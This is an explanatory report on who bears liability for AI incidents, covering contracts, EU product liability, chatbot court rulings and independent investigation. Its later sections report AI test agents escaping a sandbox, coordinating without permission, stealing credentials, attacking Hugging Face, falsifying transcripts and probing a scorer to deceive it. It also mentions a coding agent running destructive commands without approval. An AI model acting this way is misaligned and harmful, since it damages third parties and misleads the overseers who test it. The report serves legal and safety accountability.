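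The clauses have to appear in every contract in the chain. An integrator can't promise to preserve a model it doesn't control, so it needs the same promise from the developer. Version retention will probably be the hardest to obtain, because keeping an old model available is expensive and may conflict with the developer's plans to retire it. As a fallback, the developer could store the weights and settings and restore them only for a serious dispute.

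In expert determination, the parties agree in advance to be bound by a neutral expert's answer to a defined technical question. English courts will usually enforce that answer unless there was fraud, the expert answered a different question, or the contract allows a challenge for obvious mistakes. The process suits questions such as whether the scaffold sent a command to the approval step. It is riskier for a broad question such as who was responsible, because an engineer would be interpreting the contract and the parties would have little chance to appeal.

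### Mediation and what the public loses

In mediation, a neutral person helps the parties negotiate but cannot impose a decision. JAMS's *AI-on-AI Incidents* recommends it for disputes like the one that might have followed when OpenAI's models escaped a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. JAMS sells mediation and arbitration services, so it has a commercial interest, but several of its arguments are sound. Engineers from both companies could study the incident with neutral experts and agree on an account without publishing trade secrets. The companies could also promise changes to their testing or quicker warnings, whereas a court would mostly award money. They could do all this within months, while they still had reason to cooperate.

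Mediation only works if both sides can see the evidence. In 2013 the Post Office set up a mediation scheme for sub-postmasters, with the forensic accountants Second Sight investigating their cases. The accountants complained that the Post Office would not give them all the documents they needed, and the Post Office ended their work in 2015. The sub-postmasters learned much more from Fujitsu's tickets, which they obtained by suing.

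A private settlement can also keep other victims from learning about a fault. JAMS accepts this objection and concludes that mediation should not replace forensic investigations, mandatory reports or the rights of people who took no part in it. The parties in *Bates* settled after mediation for £57.75 million in December 2019, but by then the trial was over and Fraser had circulated a draft of his judgment, which he published a few days later. His findings helped other sub-postmasters to challenge their convictions. If the settlement had come before the trial, they would have had to prove Horizon's faults themselves.

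Companies could reduce this loss by agreeing, when they settle, to publish a factual account of the incident that omits the payment and any admission of fault. The account could give the model and scaffold versions, the sequence of events, the experts' tests and the repairs. A supplier with many similar customers has the strongest reason to refuse, because each of them could use the account to bring a claim.

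## Liability rules when the cause cannot be proved

Courts still have to decide a claim when the trace is lost or no expert can reproduce the failure. They apply the burden of proof, which determines which party loses if nobody proves a fact. In most civil cases the claimant has this burden and must show that its version of events is more likely true than not.

This rule can leave an injured person with nothing even when somebody was certainly at fault. Suppose the evidence shows that exactly one of three companies (the developer, the integrator or the operator) caused a loss, and the probability is one third for each. The claim then fails against all three. A log that cleared the operator would raise the probability for each of the other two to one half, which is still not enough.

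The same missing fact can also hurt either side, depending on who has to prove it. If PocketOS sued Anysphere because Cursor had not asked for approval, PocketOS would normally have to prove that approvals were switched on. If Anysphere blamed PocketOS for switching them off, it would normally have to prove that PocketOS had done so.

### Who should carry the uncertainty

Lawmakers and courts can shift this risk away from the injured person. The simplest way is to let that person claim from the operator, whatever happened inside the system. Injured people usually know which organisation they dealt with, and the operator chose the system, profits from it and has contracts with its suppliers. But the operator may have been unable to discover a fault in the model. If its suppliers have capped their liability, it may also be unable to recover what it paid in compensation, and the developer then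 has less reason to fix the fault.

Under strict liability, the maker pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The maker can change the design and spread the cost of rare accidents over all its customers. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, comparing AI to a phone charger that explodes, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. The comparison leaves out the claimant's hardest step, which is proving a defect. An exploding charger is plainly defective, but a model that issues one destructive command in 10,000 may be as safe as any competitor.

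Joint and several liability lets the injured person claim the whole loss from any one responsible party, which then seeks contributions from the others. Under this rule, and leaving aside the driver's earlier settlement, the plaintiffs in *Benavides* could have claimed all their compensation from Tesla instead of only its share. The companies, which hold most of the records, must then divide the loss among themselves and bear the risk that one of them is insolvent. However, a company with a minor role may have to pay for everyone. The rule also helps only after the claimant has shown that the company being sued is responsible at all, so the claim against three equally likely suspects would still fail.

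### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) combines strict liability with joint and several liability and makes both easier to use when evidence is missing. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. The old 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

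Software now counts as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A component can be intangible, and can be a digital service that the product needs to work. A language model that an integrator accesses over the internet therefore probably counts as a component, whether a court treats it as software or as a service.

The injured person can claim from the product's manufacturer, which includes any company that puts its own name on the product. This is usually the integrator, which is also liable for defects in components it chose to build in. The maker of a component, such as the developer, is liable too if the component made the product defective. If either is based outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is also liable. The injured person cannot claim under these rules from an operator that only uses the product, but can claim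 from one that substantially modifies it outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its instructions, its foreseeable use, its ability to learn after release and the other products people are likely to connect to it. They may not call a product defective just because a better one exists. An experiment in which a newer model avoids the harm is therefore useful evidence, but it cannot prove a defect on its own.

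A claimant who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a trace thousands of lines long. Defendants can obtain evidence from claimants in a similar way.

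The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several presumptions help:

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | An integrator has the trace and refuses to hand it over |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm | A defect | A high-risk system lacks the human oversight that the AI Act requires |
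| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use | A defect | A home assistant turns on a cooker without any request |
| The product is defective, and such defects typically cause such damage | Causation | A fire follows |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, causation or both | Experts cannot explain the model's choice, but it often recurs in re-runs |

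The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions. The last one is the most relevant to AI, but its effect is the least certain because the claimant must show that a defect or causal link is "likely". If courts read that word as "more likely than not", the claimant will have to prove almost as much as before. The presumption will help claimants much more if courts accept a lower probability.

European judges had already relaxed the rules in medical cases. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a device could count as defective because its product group failed unusually often. The patient did not have to prove a fault in that device. A claimant could try the same argument with an AI model, using repeated runs to show an abnormal failure rate. But patients are entitled to expect more of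 a defibrillator, because it keeps them alive, than users can expect of a general-purpose model.

The Directive also settles some disputes between developers and integrators. A developer escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the integrator's product or from the integrator's instructions. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release, but not if the cause was an update, or a missing safety update, within its control. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers will probably use this defence when a model behaves in a way that no test had revealed.

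Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and one that has paid can seek contributions from the others under national law. An integrator can agree by contract to waive this right against a small software supplier, but no contract can limit what the injured person may claim.

Claimants have three years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Their rights normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

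### An injured consumer and PocketOS

Suppose a woman in Lithuania buys a home assistant released in 2027. An EU integrator sells it, and it runs on an American developer's model. The assistant turns on her cooker without being asked and starts a fire, which burns her hand, destroys her kitchen and ruins a laptop she uses for both work and family photographs.

She could sue the integrator and ask for the trace. The fire report and the app's notification should make her claim plausible. If the integrator has the trace but withholds it, the court presumes a defect. The court may presume one even if the integrator hands it over, because this looks like an obvious malfunction. A fire is a typical result of an unattended cooker, so the court would then presume causation too.

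The integrator is liable to her for components it built in, so it cannot avoid liability by blaming the model. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce that liability either, although the court could reduce her compensation if she had ignored a warning. After paying her, the integrator could pursue the developer, but the cap in their contract might limit what it recovered. She could claim for the laptop, since she did not use it exclusively for work, and for the photographs, but not for lost work files.

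A claim by PocketOS would fail on several grounds, even if the company were based in the EU. The version of Cursor it used in April 2026 predates the new rules. Only natural persons can claim, and PocketOS is a company. The Directive covers the destruction of data only if nobody used them for professional purposes, and PocketOS's customers used the bookings to run their businesses. Lost income alone does not count as damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise states that companies selling agents under their own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. The people who came to collect rental cars are natural persons, but a delay or a cancelled trip does not qualify as damage.

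PocketOS's claims would therefore depend mainly on its contracts with Anysphere and Railway. The Directive leaves national contract and negligence law intact, but many courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss. PocketOS would also have no presumption of defect, and would have to seek its suppliers' logs under ordinary court rules.

### National laws and a withdrawn directive

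EU countries must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In August, three had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The German parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). German consumers will be able to claim for lost data from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

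Delay matters because a directive does not normally create duties for private companies until a country adopts it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, its judges must interpret existing law in line with the Directive where they can, but they cannot rewrite it. The national versions also differ. Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden had proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which would make the last presumption easier to obtain. It is unclear whether EU law permits this, since countries generally may not make the rules stricter or more lenient.

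A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have gone further, covering negligence claims by businesses as well as consumers. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a proven breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. PocketOS would probably have gained little from it, because a coding agent is not normally high-risk.

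The European Parliament debated the withdrawal in October 2026. Stanciuc reported that Socialist and Green members wanted new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right argued that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. Her argument is stronger on prevention than on compensation, because the AI Act sets duties and fines but gives an injured person no right to damages. That person still depends on the Product Liability Directive or national law.

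### Rulings on chatbots and vendors

Courts have begun to decide who answers for an AI system's output. The four best-known cases are at very different stages:

| Case | Defendant's role | What the court or tribunal did | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v Air Canada* | Operator | Ordered compensation | Decided in February 2024 |
| *Verbraucherzentrale NRW v Aesthetify* | Operator | Prohibited false statements | Not final in June 2026 |
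| *Mobley v Workday* | Integrator | Allowed some claims to proceed | No finding on discrimination; dispute over group claims in November 2026 |
| *Garcia v Character Technologies* | Integrator and alleged supplier of the model | Allowed most claims to proceed | The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, but the airline had no such policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which tribunal member Christopher Rivers called "a remarkable submission", according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). The airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, which did not help its case. The tribunal ordered it to pay only about 812 Canadian dollars, and a small-claims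 tribunal's decision does not bind other courts.

In the German case, a chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic medicine company, described the company's two managing doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which they were not. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued and later published the judgment. According to the judgment, Aesthetify argued that nobody could establish what had caused the answers, which might have come from the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or a combination of these. Aesthetify also said that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on accurate website texts.

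The Higher Regional Court in Hamm, which heard the case at first instance, ruled on 12 May 2026 that none of this mattered. It held that the chatbot was a technical tool that Aesthetify used to talk to customers and could control. The main evidence of control was that the company had stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter. The court also treated the contractor's failings as Aesthetify's own. It left open whether a leading question from a user would change the result.

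DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the two rulings as early signs that judges will apply the usual standards to chatbots. But the Hamm court awarded €260 in costs and issued an injunction, which requires neither carelessness nor a loss, so its ruling is weaker authority for a large damages claim. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the Hamm ruling as open to appeal at the Federal Court of Justice. Connor reported for the broadcaster DW on another German ruling, also not yet final, that held Google responsible for false AI-written search summaries. Google both developed and operated that system, so it had no supplier to blame.

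*Mobley* concerns a vendor whose customers make the final hiring decisions. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening software and was rejected each time. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let others proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, meaning that it acted on their behalf. The court rejected a separate argument that Workday was an employment agency (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026).

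Legally, an agent acts under the control of the party it represents. Employers cannot see how Workday's software ranks people, but Chang argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that they have enough control because they can switch features off, overrule a result or cancel the contract. The Hamm judges relied on similar facts to hold an operator responsible. If Chang is right, the power to reconfigure a system can help make both the operator and its vendor liable.

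In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to bring their age claims together, and more than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to undo this, describing itself as a vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge". Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that those who joined must show that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and that Workday says there is no evidence it did. Applicants never see the software do this, so they would have to prove it from records held by Workday and the employers.

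*Garcia* came closest to testing the liability of a model's supplier. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots heavily, died by suicide. She also sued Google, alleging that it had contributed to the underlying model and helped to integrate it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including one against Google as the maker of a component. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Because the case settled, the court will not decide whether they were true or what a developer owes to people harmed by another company's product.

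### Laws against blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, rules out Air Canada's argument. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the statute as one of several ways US law is adapting to agents. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that other people or companies were at fault, as when a developer blames an integrator. The claimant still has to prove the case.

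The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that publishes non-binding statements on new technology, reached a similar position for England and Wales in July 2026. AI has no legal personality, so a person or company must answer for the harm. According to Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world*, the taskforce expects contracts to remain the main way to divide responsibility along a supply chain, and courts will often turn to negligence where contracts give no protection. The taskforce saw no need for wholesale reform. That is reasonable on the question of who can be liable, but a claimant in negligence must still prove carelessness and causation, and needs the suppliers' records to do so.

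US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would divide duties by role. Developers would be liable for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about their products. A deployer (the bill's term for a company that uses or operates the system) would take on a developer's liability if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Courts would need version histories to decide whether a change was substantial. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

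### Lost and withheld records

When a party loses or withholds evidence, a court may draw an adverse inference, assuming that the evidence would have hurt that party. In US federal courts, a company must preserve electronic records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it loses them through carelessness, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge can tell a jury to assume the records were unfavorable to the company only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. Courts normally do not penalize routine deletion that happened before anyone complained, which is another reason for an operator to send preservation requests quickly.

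The EU's presumption of defect applies when a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, even without bad intent. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so an integrator that never recorded the trace, or deleted it on schedule, could argue that it has withheld nothing. The claimant could then try the presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult or, if the law required the trace, argue that its absence broke a safety rule.

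The rule on missing logs can determine whether a company saves or loses money by keeping them. Suppose an integrator faces a €1 million claim, and a full log would prove a defect in 30% of such cases and clear the product in the rest. With logs, it pays €300,000 on average. If claimants cannot prove their case without the log, an integrator that keeps none pays nothing, so logging costs it €300,000. If the court instead presumes a defect whenever the log is missing, and the integrator cannot rebut the presumption, an integrator without logs pays the full €1 million, so logging saves it €700,000.

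Such a presumption works best before an incident, when the company does not know what its logs will show. After an incident, a company that has read a damaging log would lose the claim whether it kept or deleted the log, so only additional penalties give it a reason to keep it.

An adverse inference also normally affects only the party responsible for losing the evidence. If Anthropic deleted its copy of the PocketOS run under its ordinary schedule, PocketOS could not use the deletion against Anysphere. A business that expects to be a claimant should therefore store its own traces.

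Joint and several liability gives integrators a further reason to do the same. An integrator that compensates a consumer and then pursues the developer becomes the claimant, and may have to prove that the model was at fault. To use the component maker's defence, the developer has to prove that the integrator's design or instructions caused the defect. Both would need the exact inputs that the scaffold sent to the model.

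## Independent investigation of AI incidents

An independent investigator can combine records that companies would not show one another and publish findings that none of them controls. No public body does this for AI systems in general, so outsiders mostly learn what companies agree to disclose. The best test case so far came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

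OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but those running on an unreleased research model did most of the damage. The agents took credentials and internal data, and read five customer datasets that appeared to relate to the test.

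OpenAI was the developer, integrator and operator, so it had no supplier to blame for the model. But Hugging Face first had to find out who had attacked it, and Modal, a cloud provider, had to explain why the attack had passed through software on its platform.

### What each company could see

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days after it ended. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events and could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not know which model powered the agents, or whether that model was open or hosted by a developer.

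OpenAI had the models, their instructions and transcripts of their reasoning, but did not know that its agents had attacked anyone. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its research network.

The two investigations were linked on 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Together, the three matches were strong evidence of a single incident, though any one of them might have been a coincidence. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

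If Hugging Face already had the server's name on 17 July, exchanging technical details that day could have revealed the connection three days earlier. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then, but the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own network on 19 July.

Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that a customer had published a service that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), he said the agents used this service but did not compromise Modal's platform. OpenAI also found in its report that the agents had taken control of the customer's software but not the platform beneath it.

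The customer's part took longer to establish. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face corrected its account of the third parties on 30 July. ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's test. An unknown third party had set up the service on Modal and labelled it CyberGym, the name of a related benchmark, but the service had an access point that the original CyberGym lacks. Without the correction, readers could have blamed CyberGym's creators for someone else's version.

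| Party | What it could examine | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Logs from its own servers, and agent logs it recovered from the service on Modal | The agents' identity, instructions and most of their reasoning |
| OpenAI | The models, transcripts, training records and its own network | Hugging Face's server logs |
| Modal | Its platform and its customer's account | The agents' purpose, and what they did elsewhere |
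| METR and Redwood Research | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied | The main model, its training data and events outside the agreed scope |

The combined evidence also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions (summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier, 2026). OpenAI (2026) gave the same motive in its first statement. The METR and Redwood investigators, who could read the agents' messages and reasoning, found that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

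OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still calls looking up solutions a primary driver, but acknowledges that many agents carried on after finding the correct answer. This matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would not have stopped agents that already had them.

### The terms of the METR inquiry

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the outside inquiry. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

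OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response to the incident.

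These exclusions removed most of the evidence about OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI's report says an internal team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. The inquiry covered that date, but its questions did not cover the decision. OpenAI has admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but no outsider has reported who saw them and why the tests continued.

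OpenAI's choice of data also affected what the investigators could find. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300, and more than 70,000 messages and files. With the new material, the investigators corrected at least one mistake. They had thought a name that recurred in the messages referred to a stage of a project, but it belonged to an agent that had organised much of the work.

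The team checked how much the broader set covered by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the set covered the vast majority of the relevant activity. The transcripts did not show when each action happened, so the team estimated the times and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. METR also estimated that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

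Three investigators could not read all the transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR called "often-unreliable". These agents ran mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. In one case the analysis did not make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. Repeating part of the work with another developer's model would have been a useful check.

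### Could the inquiry be independent?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

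Critics objected that OpenAI had chosen the period, supplied the data and controlled publication, and that other industries would not call such an inquiry independent. They added that investigators who hope to be invited back have a reason not to offend the company.

METR disclosed a similar conflict. It did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and wrote that this concern had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. It nevertheless stands by its conclusions, and says that OpenAI answered questions openly, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited the team back to fill gaps. METR considers the inquiry a strong precedent. Platformer points out that the law did not require OpenAI to publish so much.

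The conflict casts little doubt on the findings about what the agents did, because the investigators contradicted OpenAI's first account of the motive and listed the weaknesses of their own data. The conflict matters more for the choice of questions, because a careful answer to a narrow question can make readers think someone has examined the whole incident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also noted that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt it had given the agents, which could help show whether the instructions contributed to the attack.

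### What a root-cause inquiry would need

In July METR had published a list of the access investigators need to explain why agents misbehave, which The Decoder summarised. The OpenAI inquiry fell well short of it:

| Access METR considers necessary | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved, in similar situations | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct them | Most transcripts for the main week, with small gaps |
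| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | None |
| Retraining without suspect data, for the most thorough inquiries | None |

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. The team's work at OpenAI was roughly this kind of narrower inquiry.

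OpenAI looked for the root cause itself. It found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced them. It also blamed tasks that may have been impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The explanation is plausible, but the company under investigation chose the training records and the methods, and no outsider has repeated the analysis.

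Any integrator would be interested in OpenAI's report that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when they run with ChatGPT's normal scaffold and system prompt. If so, the test conditions contributed heavily to the incident. Here too, an outside expert would need access to the same models and test environment to confirm the result.

The main model still exists, but OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it and told METR that even OpenAI's own researchers could not use it. Restricting a model that has attacked another company makes sense for security, but supervised tests on an isolated computer should still be possible. Keeping the model instead of deleting it may turn out to be one of the most useful steps OpenAI took to preserve evidence.

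### Investigators with legal powers

The NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, can open an investigation without being invited. Federal law lets it issue subpoenas, take sworn testimony, enter an accident site and inspect related records. It alone decides how to test the evidence and who may attend the tests. In recent years it has had about 400 staff and an annual budget of roughly $140 million.

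| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB | UK automated vehicle inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts an inquiry | The company, by invitation | The Board | The inspectors |
| Who sets the scope | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed the questions | The Board, within its legal remit | The inspectors, within their legal remit |
| Power to demand evidence | None | Yes | Yes |
| Resources | Three people, six days on site, $400,000 of computing | About 400 staff and $140 million a year | Not yet in operation |

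The NTSB has applied these powers to an automated system. In March 2018 a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber built and operated the driving system, and Volvo made the car. The Board found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and the safety driver had been looking at a phone.

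Volvo then simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking system switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them. Volvo had an interest in that result, but the Board had independent data to compare it with. The Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. Because one investigator could examine the software, the vehicle and the operator's conduct together, it reached something close to the kind of finding that PocketOS, Anysphere and Railway lack.

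The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the transport secretary to appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised automated vehicles. The inspectors will be able to enter premises and demand information. Like air accident investigators, they are not supposed to assign blame. The government planned to fully implement the Act in the second half of 2027.

Neither body could have investigated the attack on Hugging Face, because it did not involve transport. An AI investigator with a general remit would also need different expertise, because it would have to run large models securely, search training data and handle competing developers' secrets. The cost of this work is hard to estimate from the OpenAI inquiry, because the $400,000 spent there covered only computing time to analyse about a week of activity.

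### Who could investigate now

Government AI institutes have many of the skills needed to investigate incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test advanced models, but both have depended mainly on developers' voluntary cooperation. Testing can also make an institute part of the dispute. The UK institute could not have judged neutrally why Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in its tests, because it had set the test conditions.

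The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. It can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and fine companies that refuse. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, just after the Hugging Face incident. They apply to models on the EU market, so an internal research prototype like the one at OpenAI might not be covered.

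Commercial forensic firms can start within hours and know how to preserve evidence. CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its findings, and Hugging Face also hired outside specialists. But the client normally decides what such a firm examines and whether to publish the results. OpenAI's report describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts it retained to assist its lawyers, so OpenAI may be able to argue that some of CrowdStrike's work is legally privileged and therefore exempt from disclosure.

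Audits examine a company's practices at regular intervals. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). A bill in the US House of Representatives also proposes audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). An auditor might notice that security alerts do not reach the right managers, but an annual review is a poor way to collect evidence that a company may delete after 30 days.

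The US briefly had a body closer to an accident investigator, the Cyber Safety Review Board. Set up in 2022, it brought together government officials and industry experts to study major cyber incidents. Its best-known report, published in April 2024, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion into the email accounts of US officials. During the review, the Board repeatedly asked Microsoft about its public statement on how the hackers had probably obtained a crucial key, and Microsoft then corrected it. This is good evidence that persistent outside questioning can improve a company's account of an incident.

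The Board could not issue subpoenas, and some of its members worked for companies that competed with those under review. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone networks. An investigative body whose members the government can dismiss during an inquiry has limited independence, even if no company controls it.

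In November 2026, members of both parties proposed a new board covering cyber incidents and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). To improve on the old one, the new board would need subpoena powers, permanent staff, secure computing facilities and protection from sudden dismissal. It would also have to be able to investigate integrators, operators and cloud providers, because an investigator that could question only frontier developers would miss most of the evidence in a case like PocketOS.

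### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside investigators also depend on employees who feel able to answer their questions. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found the three researchers had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged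 open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can have a legitimate reason to speak to an evaluator and still share something the rules prohibit. The messages, the rules and any permission the researchers had would settle much of the dispute. Either way, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious with outsiders.

The law gives such employees limited protection. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR as recipients. A public investigator could take testimony under legal protection, and a contract for a private inquiry could at least name the employees who may speak freely and state what they may share.

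### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and endangered people by using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a court to order changes, impose penalties and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices at issue.

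OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. A spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. Bonta told a press conference that OpenAI had "knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight" (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California*).

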